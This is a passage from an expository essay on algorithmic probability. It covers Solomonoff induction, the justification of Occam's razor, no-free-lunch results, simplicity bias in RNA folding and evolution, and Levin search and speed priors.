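Learning is therefore impossible if we treat all behaviours as equally likely, but possible if we treat all programs that way. Schwarz takes this as a reason to apply the principle of indifference to something like programs, since a sensible version of the principle shouldn't get in the way of induction. This may well be the best way for someone who already trusts induction to choose a principle. But it assumes that induction works, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that the past is a guide to the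 future.

The argument doesn't single out programs either. Laplace's rule of succession assigns equal prior probability to every proportion of black ravens, and it can still be used to learn from observations. After 100 ravens, all of them black, it gives a probability of 101/102 that the next one is black.

Solomonoff gave another reason to divide the possibilities by program, suggesting that we think of the input as the cause of the output. If something really had produced the world by running randomly chosen instructions, indifference between programs would be correct. Ebtekar and colleagues make a similar but more modest claim about biology. They suggest that molecules can arrange themselves into small computing devices, so creatures that compute simple functions would have been common from the start, giving selection something to work with. Both claims are about how things come into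 existence. They might be true, but having no reason to prefer one string to another doesn't justify assuming them.

### Changing the coin and the machine together

Even if we accept indifference between input strings, Sterkenburg's 2017 theorem casts doubt on how much that indifference contributes to the argument. When the machine can vary, a biased coin gives the same set of universal priors as a fair one, and so does almost any other source of random bits whose probabilities a program can calculate.

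A trick from the mathematician John von Neumann shows why this is plausible for a biased coin. The coin is flipped in pairs. A 1 followed by a 0 produces a 1, a 0 followed by a 1 produces a 0, and matching flips are discarded. If the coin lands on 1 nine times in ten, the two useful results each have probability 0.09, so the bits produced are fair. A machine that processes its biased input this way before passing it to the old machine therefore gives exactly the old prior.

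Sterkenburg's proof covers other sources by reassigning inputs. For each interpreter on the old machine, it uses a set of opening strings whose total probability under the new source matches the interpreter's. It then constructs machines that run after those openings and give their outputs the right probabilities. This could fail if a single infinite sequence had positive probability, because that probability cannot be split. The proof needs an extra step to ensure that the new machine is universal.

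Sterkenburg takes the theorem to undermine any defence of the universal prior that relies on the fair coin, but it lets the machine change along with the coin. With the machine fixed, the coin makes a large difference, as the pattern-repeating machine shows:

| Output | Probability with a fair coin | Probability if 1 comes up nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 01010101 | 14.2% | 1.0% |
| 11101111 (no repeated pattern) | 0.1% | 3.9% |

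The biased coin makes the irregular string about four times as likely as the alternating one, because the irregular string's program consists mostly of 1s. Someone with a good independent reason to use a particular machine could therefore still argue for a fair coin, and the theorem wouldn't refute that argument. But nobody has found such a reason. Without one, the advice to be indifferent between the inputs doesn't narrow down the priors at all, since the same universal priors are available whether or not one follows it.

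The theorem removes one explanation of why a learner should be biased towards simplicity, though the bias itself remains. In his 2026 chapter, Sterkenburg also questions whether the bias is useful. These priors are provably reliable because of dominance, for which any positive share of the probability is enough in the long run, and he can't see what Occam's razor adds to this.

With finite data, a preference for simple hypotheses could help, because giving the true source a larger share of the prior probability means fewer mistakes. But the preference helps only if it gives larger shares to the sources that actually occur.

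### A decline that no prior can avoid

A weak form of Occam's razor holds without generating programs by coin flips or running them on a machine. If an infinite list of hypotheses is ordered by complexity, those far enough down must be improbable under any prior, just as sufficiently long programs must make up a negligible share of random draws.

Sufficiently complex hypotheses must be improbable, but the proof of this has little to do with complexity. If someone shuffled the list of hypotheses, the same proof would show that those far enough down the shuffled list are improbable. The only relevant fact about simple hypotheses is that finitely many of them fall below any given level of complexity, so the rest of an infinite list must be at or above that level.

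The decline can also start too late to matter. Suppose we describe each rule by its shortest program, and a prior doubles a rule's probability with every extra bit up to a million bits, declining only after that. There are at most 2ˡ rules of length l, so we can scale these probabilities to add up to 1/2 and leave the other half for all the longer rules. Under this prior, a 30-bit rule is about a thousand times as probable as a 20-bit rule. The decline could also start at a trillion bits instead of a million. People will only ever consider finitely many hypotheses, and a coherent prior can favour complexity among all of them.

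The prior here applies to rules rather than programs. This matters because a prior that doubled a program's probability with each extra bit might still favour simple rules, which have so many long programs padded with dead code.

If the universe could run only programs below some maximum length, the weak razor would no longer hold, because probabilities over a finite list need not decline. Solomonoff's bound would be unaffected, since it holds for any prior.

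### Whether the world is simple in our language

The chance of drawing a program is a guide to the truth only if the world's regularities have short descriptions in the learner's language.

The no free lunch theorems show what happens without such an assumption. In the best-known version, from the 1990s, David Wolpert considered every possible way to label a set of objects with 0 or 1 and gave all the labellings equal weight. Every learning method then averages 50% accuracy on objects it hasn't seen, so Occam's razor does no better than a rule that prefers the most complicated hypothesis available.

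Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object that weighting all labellings equally is nothing like the real world. Almost all labellings are incompressible, so averaging over them mostly means averaging over problems that nobody could learn. They prove a version of the theorem showing this. Suppose that 50,000 pictures have labels drawn at random from ten classes. With 99% probability, a classifier with a 10,000-bit description can't do much better than guessing, even on the pictures whose labels it has seen. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct labels is at most about 11.5%, ignoring a small constant, compared with 10% for guessing.

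Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether real labels are like this. A trained neural network assigns a probability to each possible label, and a standard coding method can use these probabilities to store the true labels, using about −log₂ p bits for a label with probability p. The total size must also include a compressed copy of the network and the code to run it. They applied the method to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two well-known sets of small photographs, and to a range of data tables. For both photograph sets and most of the tables, the total was well below the size of the labels stored directly.

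Labels that compress well are very strong evidence against equal weights. If labels are random, fewer than one set in 2ᵏ can be compressed by k bits in a language fixed beforehand. Storing 50,000 labels from ten classes directly takes about 166,000 bits. If a network and the corrections to its errors took 100,000 bits, the chance of random labels compressing that much would be below 2⁻⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰.

A sceptic might object that researchers designed these networks for photographs, so the language wasn't neutral. But Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and flight delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a network built for photographs on the result. The network's built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together makes no sense for such data. The network still predicted well, and a bound like the Occam bound, calculated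 from its compressed size, accounted for most of its performance. They infer that very different datasets share a common structure, and that a general preference for low complexity is enough to exploit much of it.

This evidence may not support conclusions about the world in general, because people collect and publish datasets when they expect the labels to be predictable and have little use for random ones. It shows that the problems people choose to work on are compressible, which may be all an engineer needs, but it doesn't show that nature is compressible.

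The other problem is circularity. The measurements concern data that already exist, and a sceptic about induction wants to know why the next dataset should be compressible too. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that past success can't answer this by itself. Suppose someone has solved many learning problems and found a simple rule behind each. We can treat the whole series as one large learning problem, in which each solution is a data point. If every series is equally probable, the simple solutions so far give no evidence about the next one, just as 999 black ravens gave no evidence about the last. Past success is evidence that simplicity will keep working only if we already favour series in which it does.

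The compressibility evidence can't justify induction without prior assumptions, but Goldblum and colleagues don't need it to, because they are arguing against the belief that every kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. Anyone who already expects future problems to resemble past ones in some way can use their results to decide which similarity to expect. Low complexity in ordinary programming languages is a well-supported choice.

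Even in a compressible world, the conclusion covers less than people usually mean by Occam's razor. The hypotheses in Solomonoff's theory are programs that generate all the data, past and future, while everyday claims are much less specific. Schwarz gives the example of "it is windy and sunny" and "it is windy or sunny", which are equally simple sentences. The second is more probable unless wind and sun always go together, because it is also true when only one of them occurs. An everyday claim gets its probability from all the programs that make it true, so the length of the sentence is a poor guide to how probable it is.

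### Convergence or computability

Defenders of Solomonoff's method often answer two objections to it separately. One objection is that the choice of machine, and so of prior, is arbitrary. They reply that learners who start with different universal priors will, with probability 1, end up making the same predictions. This follows from a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, because each universal prior dominates all the others. The other objection is that no program can calculate a universal prior. They reply that programs can approximate one, and that an unreachable ideal can still guide practice.

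The two answers don't work together. A learner who uses an approximation has a computable prior, and any such prior gives zero probability to the computable sequence in which each symbol is the one the prior makes less likely, given the symbols before it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this construction in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal inductive method.

Two approximations can be based on different machines or on different ways of cutting the calculation short. Each rules out its own troublesome sequence but may give some probability to the other's, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that if one prior gives some probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they are updated on the same data. A grue speaker and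 a green speaker who both use approximations have no guarantee of ever agreeing.

So a defender of the argument must choose between a method that converges but that nobody can use, and a usable approximation whose results may always depend on the choice of language.

Allowing only approximations that agree about which sequences are impossible would ensure that they converge. But they would all rule out some computable sequence before seeing any data, and the universal prior was attractive because it assumed nothing beyond computability.

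A defender could also say that the uncomputable prior represents what they really believe and that the approximations are only tools for applying it, much as someone can believe in the exact value of π while calculating with 3.14. But a program can calculate π to any accuracy with a known limit on the error, and Sterkenburg explains that this is impossible for the universal prior's predictions. An approximation will eventually settle on the right probability, but a longer calculation may be further from it than a shorter one, and nobody can tell when to stop. If the learner uses a computable rule for stopping, its predictions are computable and Putnam's argument applies to them. It is also unclear what would make it true that a person or a machine, whose behaviour is presumably computable, has one uncomputable prior rather than another.

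Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the theory describes a learner with unlimited computing power, and use it as a standard for how much anyone could learn from the data. They acknowledge that any computable predictor can do worse than some other predictor by an unlimited margin, even if the two take about the same time to run. Sterkenburg draws the stronger conclusion that no universal method of prediction exists.

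The dilemma is least serious for subjective Bayesians, who never expected a prior to be free of assumptions. They regard a universal prior on a particular machine as one opinion among many, and they can prefer short programs in Python because that preference, like their other opinions, fits what they already believe about the world.

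## Simplicity bias in machines that cannot run every program

A strand of RNA folds back on itself and forms bonds in places that depend on the order of its letters. Folding therefore works like a machine that takes a sequence as input and produces a pattern of bonds as output. The machine is very limited, because no sequence will make it imitate another machine or print the digits of π. Researchers can still give random inputs to RNA folding, and to many other processes in science that turn inputs into outputs, just as the learner gives coin flips to a universal machine.

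Under Levin's coding theorem, a universal machine prints x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. The theorem doesn't apply directly to a machine that cannot run every program. Dingle and colleagues explained in 2018 that no program can calculate K(x) for every x, that the size of the constant factor is unknown, and that the proof relies on a machine that can run any program. They derived a weaker result that does apply to ordinary maps from inputs to outputs.

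### The half of the theorem that survives

The coding theorem sets both a lower and an upper limit on the probability of x. The lower limit depends on the machine running the shortest program for x, which an ordinary map may be unable to do. The string 00001111 has the short description "four 0s, then four 1s", but the pattern-repeating machine can't follow that instruction. It prints the string only when a ten-bit program writes it out in full, so 00001111 is as rare as the irregular string 01101000.

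Let f be a map whose inputs are strings of n bits. The upper limit still holds when f cannot run every program, because the proof uses a universal machine, rather than f, to run the description of x.

1. Run f on all 2ⁿ inputs. Unlike a universal machine, f always finishes.
2. Count the inputs that lead to each output x, and divide by 2ⁿ to get its probability P(x).
3. Give each output a codeword, so that no codeword is the beginning of another. A standard method gives x a codeword of about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits.

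Anyone who knows f and n can repeat these steps and look up which output a codeword stands for. Let K(x|f,n) be the length of the shortest program that prints x on a universal machine that already has f and n. This length is at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant c, so

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + c).

On the pattern-repeating machine, 01010101 gets a codeword of four bits and 01101000 gets one of eleven.

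This limit still depends on f. The altered version of that machine prints 01101000 for 256 of its 1,024 inputs, so the string gets a codeword of only three bits. The codeword is this short because the description of the machine already contains the string. To get a limit that depends on x alone, one has to assume that f and n take few bits to describe compared with x, so that K(x|f,n) is close to K(x).

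The last step replaces K(x), which nobody can calculate, with an estimate K̃(x) from a compression method. Dingle and colleagues mostly use one from 1976 by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv. It splits a string into patterns it hasn't met before, and a string with few distinct patterns gets a low value. The result is

P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where a and b depend on the map but not on x. This step is an approximation that they expect to work for many maps, and they don't claim to have proved it.

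The slope a corrects for the scale of the compression estimate. Dingle and colleagues expect the limit for the most complex outputs to be about 1/N, where N is the number of possible outputs. If b is 0, this makes a equal to log₂ N divided by the largest value of K̃. A researcher who can estimate N and the largest K̃ can therefore predict how fast the limit falls without measuring any probabilities.

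### When to expect the bias

Dingle and colleagues ask for a simple map with far more inputs than outputs. They also ask for many outputs, because simplicity bias is hard to see in a small system. For example, RNA sequences of about ten letters show it much less clearly than longer ones.

The map must also be nonlinear. Like the machine that ignores the last two of its ten bits, any linear map on bits sends equally many inputs to each output it can reach, so it can't favour simple ones.

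Finally, the map shouldn't produce many pseudorandom outputs, which look irregular but have short programs, like the digits of π. A compression method gives these outputs a high K̃, so a map that often produced them would seem to favour complex outputs, even though the limit in terms of the true K would still hold.

### Four maps and a random matrix

Dingle and colleagues tested the formula on maps from several fields:

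| Map | Random input | Output | Share of outputs that takes half of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | A sequence of 55 letters | The pattern of bonds | Under 0.1% |
| Circadian clock | 15 parameters with eight possible values each | 50 bits recording when the amount of a chemical rises or falls | 2% |
| Trading model | Random price movements over 40 steps | 40 bits recording whether the price is above or below its usual level | 0.6% |
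| Plant-growth grammars | Drawing rules of up to nine symbols | A branching shape | 3% |

There are about 1.3 × 10³³ RNA sequences of this length and roughly 10¹³ structures, so nobody can count them all. The researchers folded 20,000 random sequences with standard software and used a sampling method to estimate how many sequences share each structure. The predicted slope was 0.32, so ten extra units of estimated complexity reduce the limit about ninefold. The probabilities of the most probable structures at each level of complexity closely followed this limit.

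In the circadian model, a set of nine differential equations, most outputs from random parameters were within a factor of 10 to 100 of the limit. The trading model and the grammars showed the same decline. The slopes are the stronger evidence because they came from the number of outputs and the range of complexities, whereas the researchers adjusted the height of each line, b, using sampled data.

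In all four maps, most inputs lead to just a few outputs. A fifth map shows that this can happen without a preference for simplicity. It uses a 32-by-32 grid filled at random with +1 and −1. For each row, it adds up the entries in the columns where a 32-bit input has a 1, then outputs 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. More than half of the inputs lead to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map is about as uneven as RNA folding, but its likely outputs are no simpler than its unlikely ones.

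The bias comes from the balance of +1s and −1s in each row. A row with twenty +1s and twelve −1s gives a 1 for about 94% of inputs, while a row with the numbers reversed gives a 1 for only about 11%. The most common outputs therefore mostly show which rows have more +1s than −1s. In a random grid, that pattern is as irregular as a series of coin flips. The map is far from simple, because the grid holds 1,024 random bits and each output has only 32.

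To vary the complexity of the map, Dingle and colleagues filled in only the first row of the grid freely and made every later row a copy of the one above, shifted by one place. They tried 25,000 such grids with 20 rows each, and the outputs favoured simplicity only when the first row was very simple. No theory yet predicts how simple a map has to be for the bias to appear. The map from a neural network's weights to the function it computes therefore needs its own test, since it might strongly favour some functions regardless of how simple they are.

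### Simple outputs that are rare

Some simple outputs can be extremely rare, because their probability has no lower limit. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2019) compares two symmetric structures that RNA sequences of 15 letters can form. Both have the same estimated complexity, but one is about 560 times as likely as the other. The rarer one contains several isolated bonds, which the chemistry of RNA makes hard to form.

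They also show that such outputs can't take up much of the total probability. Suppose that an input p leads to x. One can describe p by first describing x and then giving p's position in the list of inputs that lead to x. The list has P(x) · 2ⁿ entries, so the position takes n + log₂ P(x) bits. If P(x) is Δ bits below the limit, meaning that it equals 2^(−K(x)−Δ), the whole description takes

K(x) + n − K(x) − Δ = n − Δ bits,

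ignoring constants. So every input that leads to x can be compressed by Δ bits, and few strings can be compressed that much. All the outputs at least Δ bits below the limit therefore have a total probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1). For ten bits, this is about one draw in 500.

A machine that copies its eight input bits is an extreme case. The output 00000000 is simple, but it comes up on average only once in 256 random draws, because only one input produces it, and that input is equally regular.

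Complexity therefore predicts an output's probability better when the output comes from a random input than when it is picked evenly from a list of all possible outputs. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022) measured the difference in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* by taking pairs of outputs and guessing that the simpler one was more probable. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. For a finite state transducer, a machine with a few internal states and no other memory, they were right 79% of the time when the outputs came from random inputs and 63% when they picked outputs evenly from the full list. For RNA the figures were 78% and 71%, but the 71% is probably too high because their list contained only structures that had turned up in sampling.

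One of the maps turns each series of World Bank statistics into 16 bits that record whether each value is above or below the series average. A run of 0s followed by a run of 1s is common, because any steady growth produces it. A run of 1s with a single 0 in the middle has the same estimated complexity but is about a thousand times rarer, because it needs one very low value between high ones. Compression methods also treat 0s and 1s alike, while a natural process may favour one of them or rarely switch between them.

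Poor complexity estimates don't explain these cases. If the compression method had missed a pattern, it would have overestimated the output's complexity, and the output would have appeared above the limit instead of below it. Alaskandarani and Dingle conclude that researchers should expect rare simple outputs from any real process unless they have good reason to think the process runs arbitrary programs.

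This seriously restricts a learner whose hypotheses come from such a map, because the map may favour simple rules overall and still give almost no probability to the simple rule that generated the data. Guess and check would then take a very long time to find that rule, and the bound for random survivors would require more examples because it depends on the rule's probability.

### Machines small enough to count

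Another approach keeps the machines general but makes them very small. Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil ran large collections of tiny Turing machines and counted how often the machines produced each short string. They then used the coding theorem to estimate a string's Kolmogorov complexity as −log₂ of its frequency. This is useful for strings of a few bits, which are too short for ordinary compression methods. For the smallest machines, mathematicians know the most steps a machine can take before stopping, so any machine that runs longer will never stop and can be left out.

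Dingle and colleagues cite this work as a sign that predictions about small systems can succeed despite the theorem's unknown constants. However, an estimate of complexity that assumes the theorem can't also be used to test it. *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map* (Hamzi and Dingle, 2024) describes a more independent comparison by Zenil and Delahaye, who counted strings of about five bits in hard drives, DNA fragments and images. The frequencies were correlated with those from simple computing devices such as cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change by a fixed rule. There are only 32 possible strings of five bits, so a shared tendency to repeat the last symbol could explain much of the correlation.

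For one kind of machine, the probabilities can be worked out exactly. Fink, in *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam’s razor*, gives the example of a person whose mood depends on the moods of Alice and Bob, which in turn both depend on the moods of Carol and Dan. Each mood is either happy or sad, so there are 16 ways for one mood to depend on two others. If someone picks all three dependencies at random, there are 16³, or 4,096, combinations. But there are still only 16 ways for the person's mood to depend on Carol's and Dan's:

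| How the person's mood depends on Carol and Dan | Probability |
|---|---|
| Always happy, whatever their moods | 16.6% |
| Happy if at least one of them is happy | 5.3% |
| The same as Carol's | 4.1% |

Without the middle layer, each of the 16 would have a probability of 6.25%. The bias arises because a layer can't restore information lost in the layers below it. For any two of the four possible combinations of Carol's and Dan's moods, there is a 1/4 chance that neither Alice's mood nor Bob's differs between them. The person at the top then can't react differently to the two combinations, and neither could anyone in a layer added above.

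Fink solved the general case, in which every layer has k members and each depends on all k members of the layer below. As he adds layers, the probability of a function, apart from the two constant ones, approaches 2^(−I), where I is the number of bits needed to specify the function by his method. But at a depth of around 2ᵏ layers, the constant functions dominate and the machine's output no longer depends on its inputs. With two members per layer, the constant functions already have 62% of the probability after three extra layers.

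Fink's measure of complexity is cruder than Kolmogorov complexity, because it depends only on how many input combinations give the answer "happy". A function that gives "happy" whenever an odd number of its inputs are "happy" does so for exactly half of the combinations. It is therefore as rare as the most irregular functions, even though its program is very short.

The logistic map, a standard example from chaos theory, shows how noise affects the bias. It starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with μx(1 − x), where μ is fixed. Hamzi and Dingle ran it for 25 steps from random starting points, writing 1 for values of at least 0.5 and 0 for smaller ones. When μ is close to 4, the sequence is chaotic and no string is much more likely than the rest, so there is no bias. When μ is 1, the values settle towards 0 and every bit is soon 0.

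Adding measurement errors to the values gradually removed the bias. The logarithm of the highest probabilities fell with complexity at a slope of −0.12 with errors of up to 0.01, −0.10 with errors of up to 0.17, and −0.04 with errors of up to 0.45. Large errors change bits regardless of the pattern, which brings the probabilities of all strings closer together. Hamzi and Dingle suggest that noise may also explain why some earlier studies found shallower slopes than the theory predicts.

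Noise inside the process can have the opposite effect. With μ equal to 1, adding a random push of up to 0.375 at every step made the map produce a variety of strings instead of settling down, with a clear bias towards simple ones.

### Evolution as a sampler

Mutations change genes regardless of the shapes those genes will produce. If simple shapes need fewer instructions, random mutations should produce them more often, and selection will have more of them to act on. Evolution would in this respect resemble guess and check, with mutation supplying the guesses and selection checking them.

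Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, tested this with simulated shapes made of square tiles. A genome of bits determined which tiles were available and which edges stuck together. Selection favoured shapes of exactly 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 of these were equally fit. The 17 most symmetric shapes, about one in 770,000 of these, made up around 30% of the outcomes.

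Selection can't have caused this preference, because no 16-tile shape had an advantage over another. As with guess and check, a test that only accepts or rejects doesn't change the relative odds of the shapes that pass. How often each shape won in the simulations closely matched how often it came up among 100 million random genomes.

In a real population, each genome is a slightly changed copy of an earlier one, so the draws are not independent. Johnston and colleagues rely on earlier work about the "arrival of the frequent", which predicts that when a map is strongly biased, new forms appear in a population at rates roughly proportional to their shares of all genomes. The prediction covers a wide range of population sizes and mutation rates. A more common form may then take over before a fitter one appears.

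Johnston and colleagues' evidence from nature includes 34,287 protein complexes, which are clusters of proteins that stick together. They measured the complexity of a cluster by the number of different contact surfaces it needs. Among clusters of six proteins, the most common structures needed few kinds of surface and were highly symmetric. The frequencies resembled those of the simulated tile shapes, although the researchers think the match is so close partly by chance. The database also contains only structures that researchers have chosen to study and managed to determine.

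Random sampling predicts much of how often different RNA structures occur in nature, even though natural RNA molecules have functions and have passed through selection. About three million structures are possible for sequences of 30 letters, but a database of 40,554 natural sequences contains only 17,603 of these, most of them simple. A structure's frequency in the database had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For sequences of 100 letters, with structures grouped into broad types of shape, the correlation was 0.92.

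Symmetry could also arise because selection favours it. *Optima and Simplicity in Nature* (2022) argues that the best solution to a problem with simple physical constraints is often simple itself. Selection for the best shape would then lead to symmetry even if mutation were not biased towards it. The RNA results are harder to explain this way, because random sampling predicts how common particular structures are and not just that simple ones are common. It is harder to tell the two explanations apart with the protein data, because a symmetric cluster may be both easier to produce and work better.

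Selection can favour asymmetry too. The neuroscientists Sebastian Ocklenburg and Annakarina Mundorf raised the example of brains, whose two halves have partly different functions. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Ocklenburg and Mundorf*, agree that complex and asymmetric structures are common in biology and often useful. They say that evidence about bias is hard to obtain because it requires knowing which forms could have evolved but didn't. They make two testable predictions. Random mutations should tend to make structures simpler, and early forms should be simpler than later ones because populations will have had less time to find rare variants.

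This kind of evidence is harder to find for whole organisms, because biologists have far less data on how bodies develop than on RNA or protein clusters. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found simplicity bias in Dawkins's biomorphs, a computer model of development.

Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, study single mutations, which change an existing form x into a new form y. Their limit on the probability of this change replaces the complexity of y with K̃(y|x), the information needed to produce y when x is known. They estimate this quantity by compressing x and y together and subtracting the complexity of x alone. A mutation should then be unlikely to produce a form that is both complex and very different from x.

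The limit was tested on five models. In the circadian model, mutations produced forms with a higher K̃(y|x) less often, as predicted, for 99% of starting points. This held for only about half of the starting points in the model of tile shapes and in a simplified model of protein folding. It was harder to predict how fast the probabilities fall, and in the circadian model the predicted slope was right for only 14% of starting points. In a model of how seals' teeth develop, random parameters produced teeth with few cusps much more often than teeth with many, because complex teeth required many parameters to have suitable values at once.

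Another of the five models was the random matrix, now with 15 rows and columns. Random inputs again did not favour simple outputs, but single mutations usually followed the new limit, though only weakly. Changing one input bit changes each row's total by at most 1, so most output bits stay the same. The new output then resembles the old one, so K̃(y|x) is low even if both are complex. Success on this test may therefore show only that small mutations usually have small effects, which biologists already knew.

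## Why blind sampling is too slow, and faster ways to search programs

Evolution has run for billions of years across enormous populations. A learner that guesses programs and checks them on a computer has far less time, so the number of guesses it needs matters.

The average number of draws, N, is 1/A, where A is the probability of accepting a draw. The learner always makes one draw, and with probability 1 − A it has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − A)N, which gives N = 1/A. The number of draws varies widely, and about one search in twenty takes more than three times the average.

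On the pattern-repeating machine, N is about 7 for the output 01010101 and 1,024 for 01101000. On a universal machine, hitting one particular 100-bit program takes 2¹⁰⁰ draws on average, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. At a billion draws a second, that would take about 4 × 10¹³ years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would reduce the time only as much as shortening the program by about 20 bits. Working through a list of programs would avoid repeats, but there can be up to 2¹⁰⁰ self-delimiting programs of 100 bits or fewer, and the right one may be near the end.

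As programs get longer, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of draws. Finding a 110-bit program takes about 1,000 times as many draws as finding a 100-bit one, but the Occam bound requires only about 140 more examples for an error of 5%.

With very little data, the search can end much sooner, because a program that simply stores the data is short enough to be sampled by chance. Such a program is no use for prediction. Once there are enough data that storing them takes a long program, the search becomes slow, but the program it finds starts to be useful.

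### Programs that never finish

Counting draws assumes that the learner can finish checking each sampled program. The learner can reject a program as soon as it prints a symbol that contradicts the data. But a program that has correctly printed 010 and is still running may print the next symbol in a second, in a century or never.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, loops for ever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops otherwise, so H would be wrong about D.

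If the learner gave up on every program after a million steps, it would discard slower programs that fit the data. No formula can calculate a safe limit from a program's length either, because running a program up to that limit would then show whether it ever stops, and no algorithm can determine that for every program.

A learner can at least keep one program from blocking the rest by running them all in turn, as in the proof of the coding theorem. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a schedule in which the first program runs on every second step, the next on every second remaining step, and so on. As more programs turn out to fit the data, their total probability rises towards the universal prior's value.

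This doesn't give reliable predictions at any particular moment, because the programs still running could add an unknown amount of probability to either outcome. Suppose that after a day the learner has found programs with a total probability of 0.02 that print 0 next, and programs with a total of 0.01 that print 1 next. The estimated chance of a 0 is then 67%. If a slow program with probability 0.03 later prints a 1, the estimate drops to 33%.

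A cleverer method can't remove this uncertainty. The universal prior learns to predict every computable sequence, and by Putnam's argument, no computable predictor can do this. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, point out that the same reasoning applies to more limited predictors. A method that learns to predict every sequence in some class of computational difficulty must be harder to compute than the sequences in that class.

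### Levin search

In 1973, Levin described a search that doesn't need to know which programs stop. *Algorithmic Information Theory* introduces the idea with two methods for solving the same problem. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both at half speed and will have an answer in twice the time the faster one needs. Levin search does this with all programs, giving a program of l bits a share 2⁻ˡ of the computing time. Filan and colleagues set it out in phases:

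1. In phase i, run every program of at most i bits from the beginning. A program of l bits gets 2ⁱ⁻ˡ steps.
2. Check the output of each program.
3. Stop if an output passes the check. Otherwise go on to phase i + 1, which gives every program twice as long.

In phase 10, for example, a three-bit program gets 128 steps and a ten-bit program gets one. The learner needs a quick way to check answers because, as *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes, a program can output anything. For prediction, the learner compares the output with the data.

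The time this takes has a simple limit. The probabilities 2⁻ˡ of self-delimiting programs add up to at most 1, so phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and the first k phases together take fewer than 2ᵏ⁺¹. Suppose that some program of l bits passes the check after t steps, counting the time for the check. It gets enough time in the first phase whose number is at least l + log₂ t. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

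4 × 2ˡ × t steps.

If the problem is to factorise a number, t grows with the size of the number but 2ˡ does not. Levin search is therefore slower than the best factorising program by at most a constant factor, even if nobody has discovered that program. But if the program has 1,000 bits, the factor is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) gives this constant as the reason the method has limited practical use. For a 100-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps, the limit is about 5 × 10³³ steps. Levin search keeps the learner from waiting for ever on one program, but the search time still grows exponentially with the program's length.

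It also changes which program the learner ends up with. Suppose two programs fit the data but disagree about the next symbol. One is 10 bits long and runs for 2⁵⁰ steps, which takes 13 days at a billion steps a second. The other is 30 bits long and runs for 2¹⁰ steps, which takes about a microsecond. A learner who drew programs by coin flips and could wait for each to finish would be about a million times as likely to draw the slow one.

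Levin search reaches the fast program in phase 40, within about 37 minutes. By then the slow program, which would not finish until phase 60, has run for at most about a second in any phase. Doubling a program's running time delays it as much as adding one bit to its length, so the search favours programs with a low l + log₂ t. The lowest value for any program that prints x is called Kt(x), and unlike K(x) it is computable.

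### The speed prior

In *The Speed Prior* (2002), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built running time into the prior itself. He objected that the universal prior gives a high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. He assumed instead that the data come from a machine with limited computing resources. The total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should then shrink at least as fast as 1/t.

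He defines the speed prior by a coin-flipping procedure, which starts with an empty program and an allowance of one step:

1. If the machine has used more steps than its allowance, flip a coin. Heads doubles the allowance and tails ends the run.
2. If the machine needs another bit of its program, flip a coin to choose the bit, and halve the allowance.

Each bit the machine reads halves its allowance, so running an l-bit program for t steps takes about l + log₂ t heads, plus the l flips that choose the bits. Filan and colleagues prove that the program's probability is about 2⁻²ˡ/t, so length is penalised twice. They propose a variant that weights each program by 2⁻ˡ/t, which makes the same trade between length and time as Levin search.

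| | 10 bits, 2⁵⁰ steps | 30 bits, 2¹⁰ steps | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻³⁰ | The slow program, by a factor of a million |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | about 2⁻⁷⁰ | about 2⁻⁷⁰ | Neither |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 2⁻⁶⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | The fast program, by a factor of a million |

Both speed priors are computable, because slow programs contribute little to them. After k phases of the search, all later phases together can add at most 2⁻ᵏ to Schmidhuber's prior, so the learner can tell when an estimate is good enough. The calculation is still very slow. Filan and colleagues show that it takes at most exponential time in the length of the data for Schmidhuber's prior, and at most doubly exponential time for their variant. They also prove that neither prior can always be computed in polynomial time, meaning within some fixed power of the length.

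The variant loses little accuracy when the data are easy to compute. Suppose that a 100-bit program prints the first n symbols of a sequence in n² steps. A predictor using the universal prior makes at most about 69 mistakes on average, however long the sequence. With the variant, the limit is 100 ln 2 + ln n², which is about 97 for the first million symbols and rises slowly after that. Filan and colleagues also have a bound for their variant when the source is partly random. They could not prove one for Schmidhuber's prior, which penalises random data heavily because it counts every stored random bit twice.

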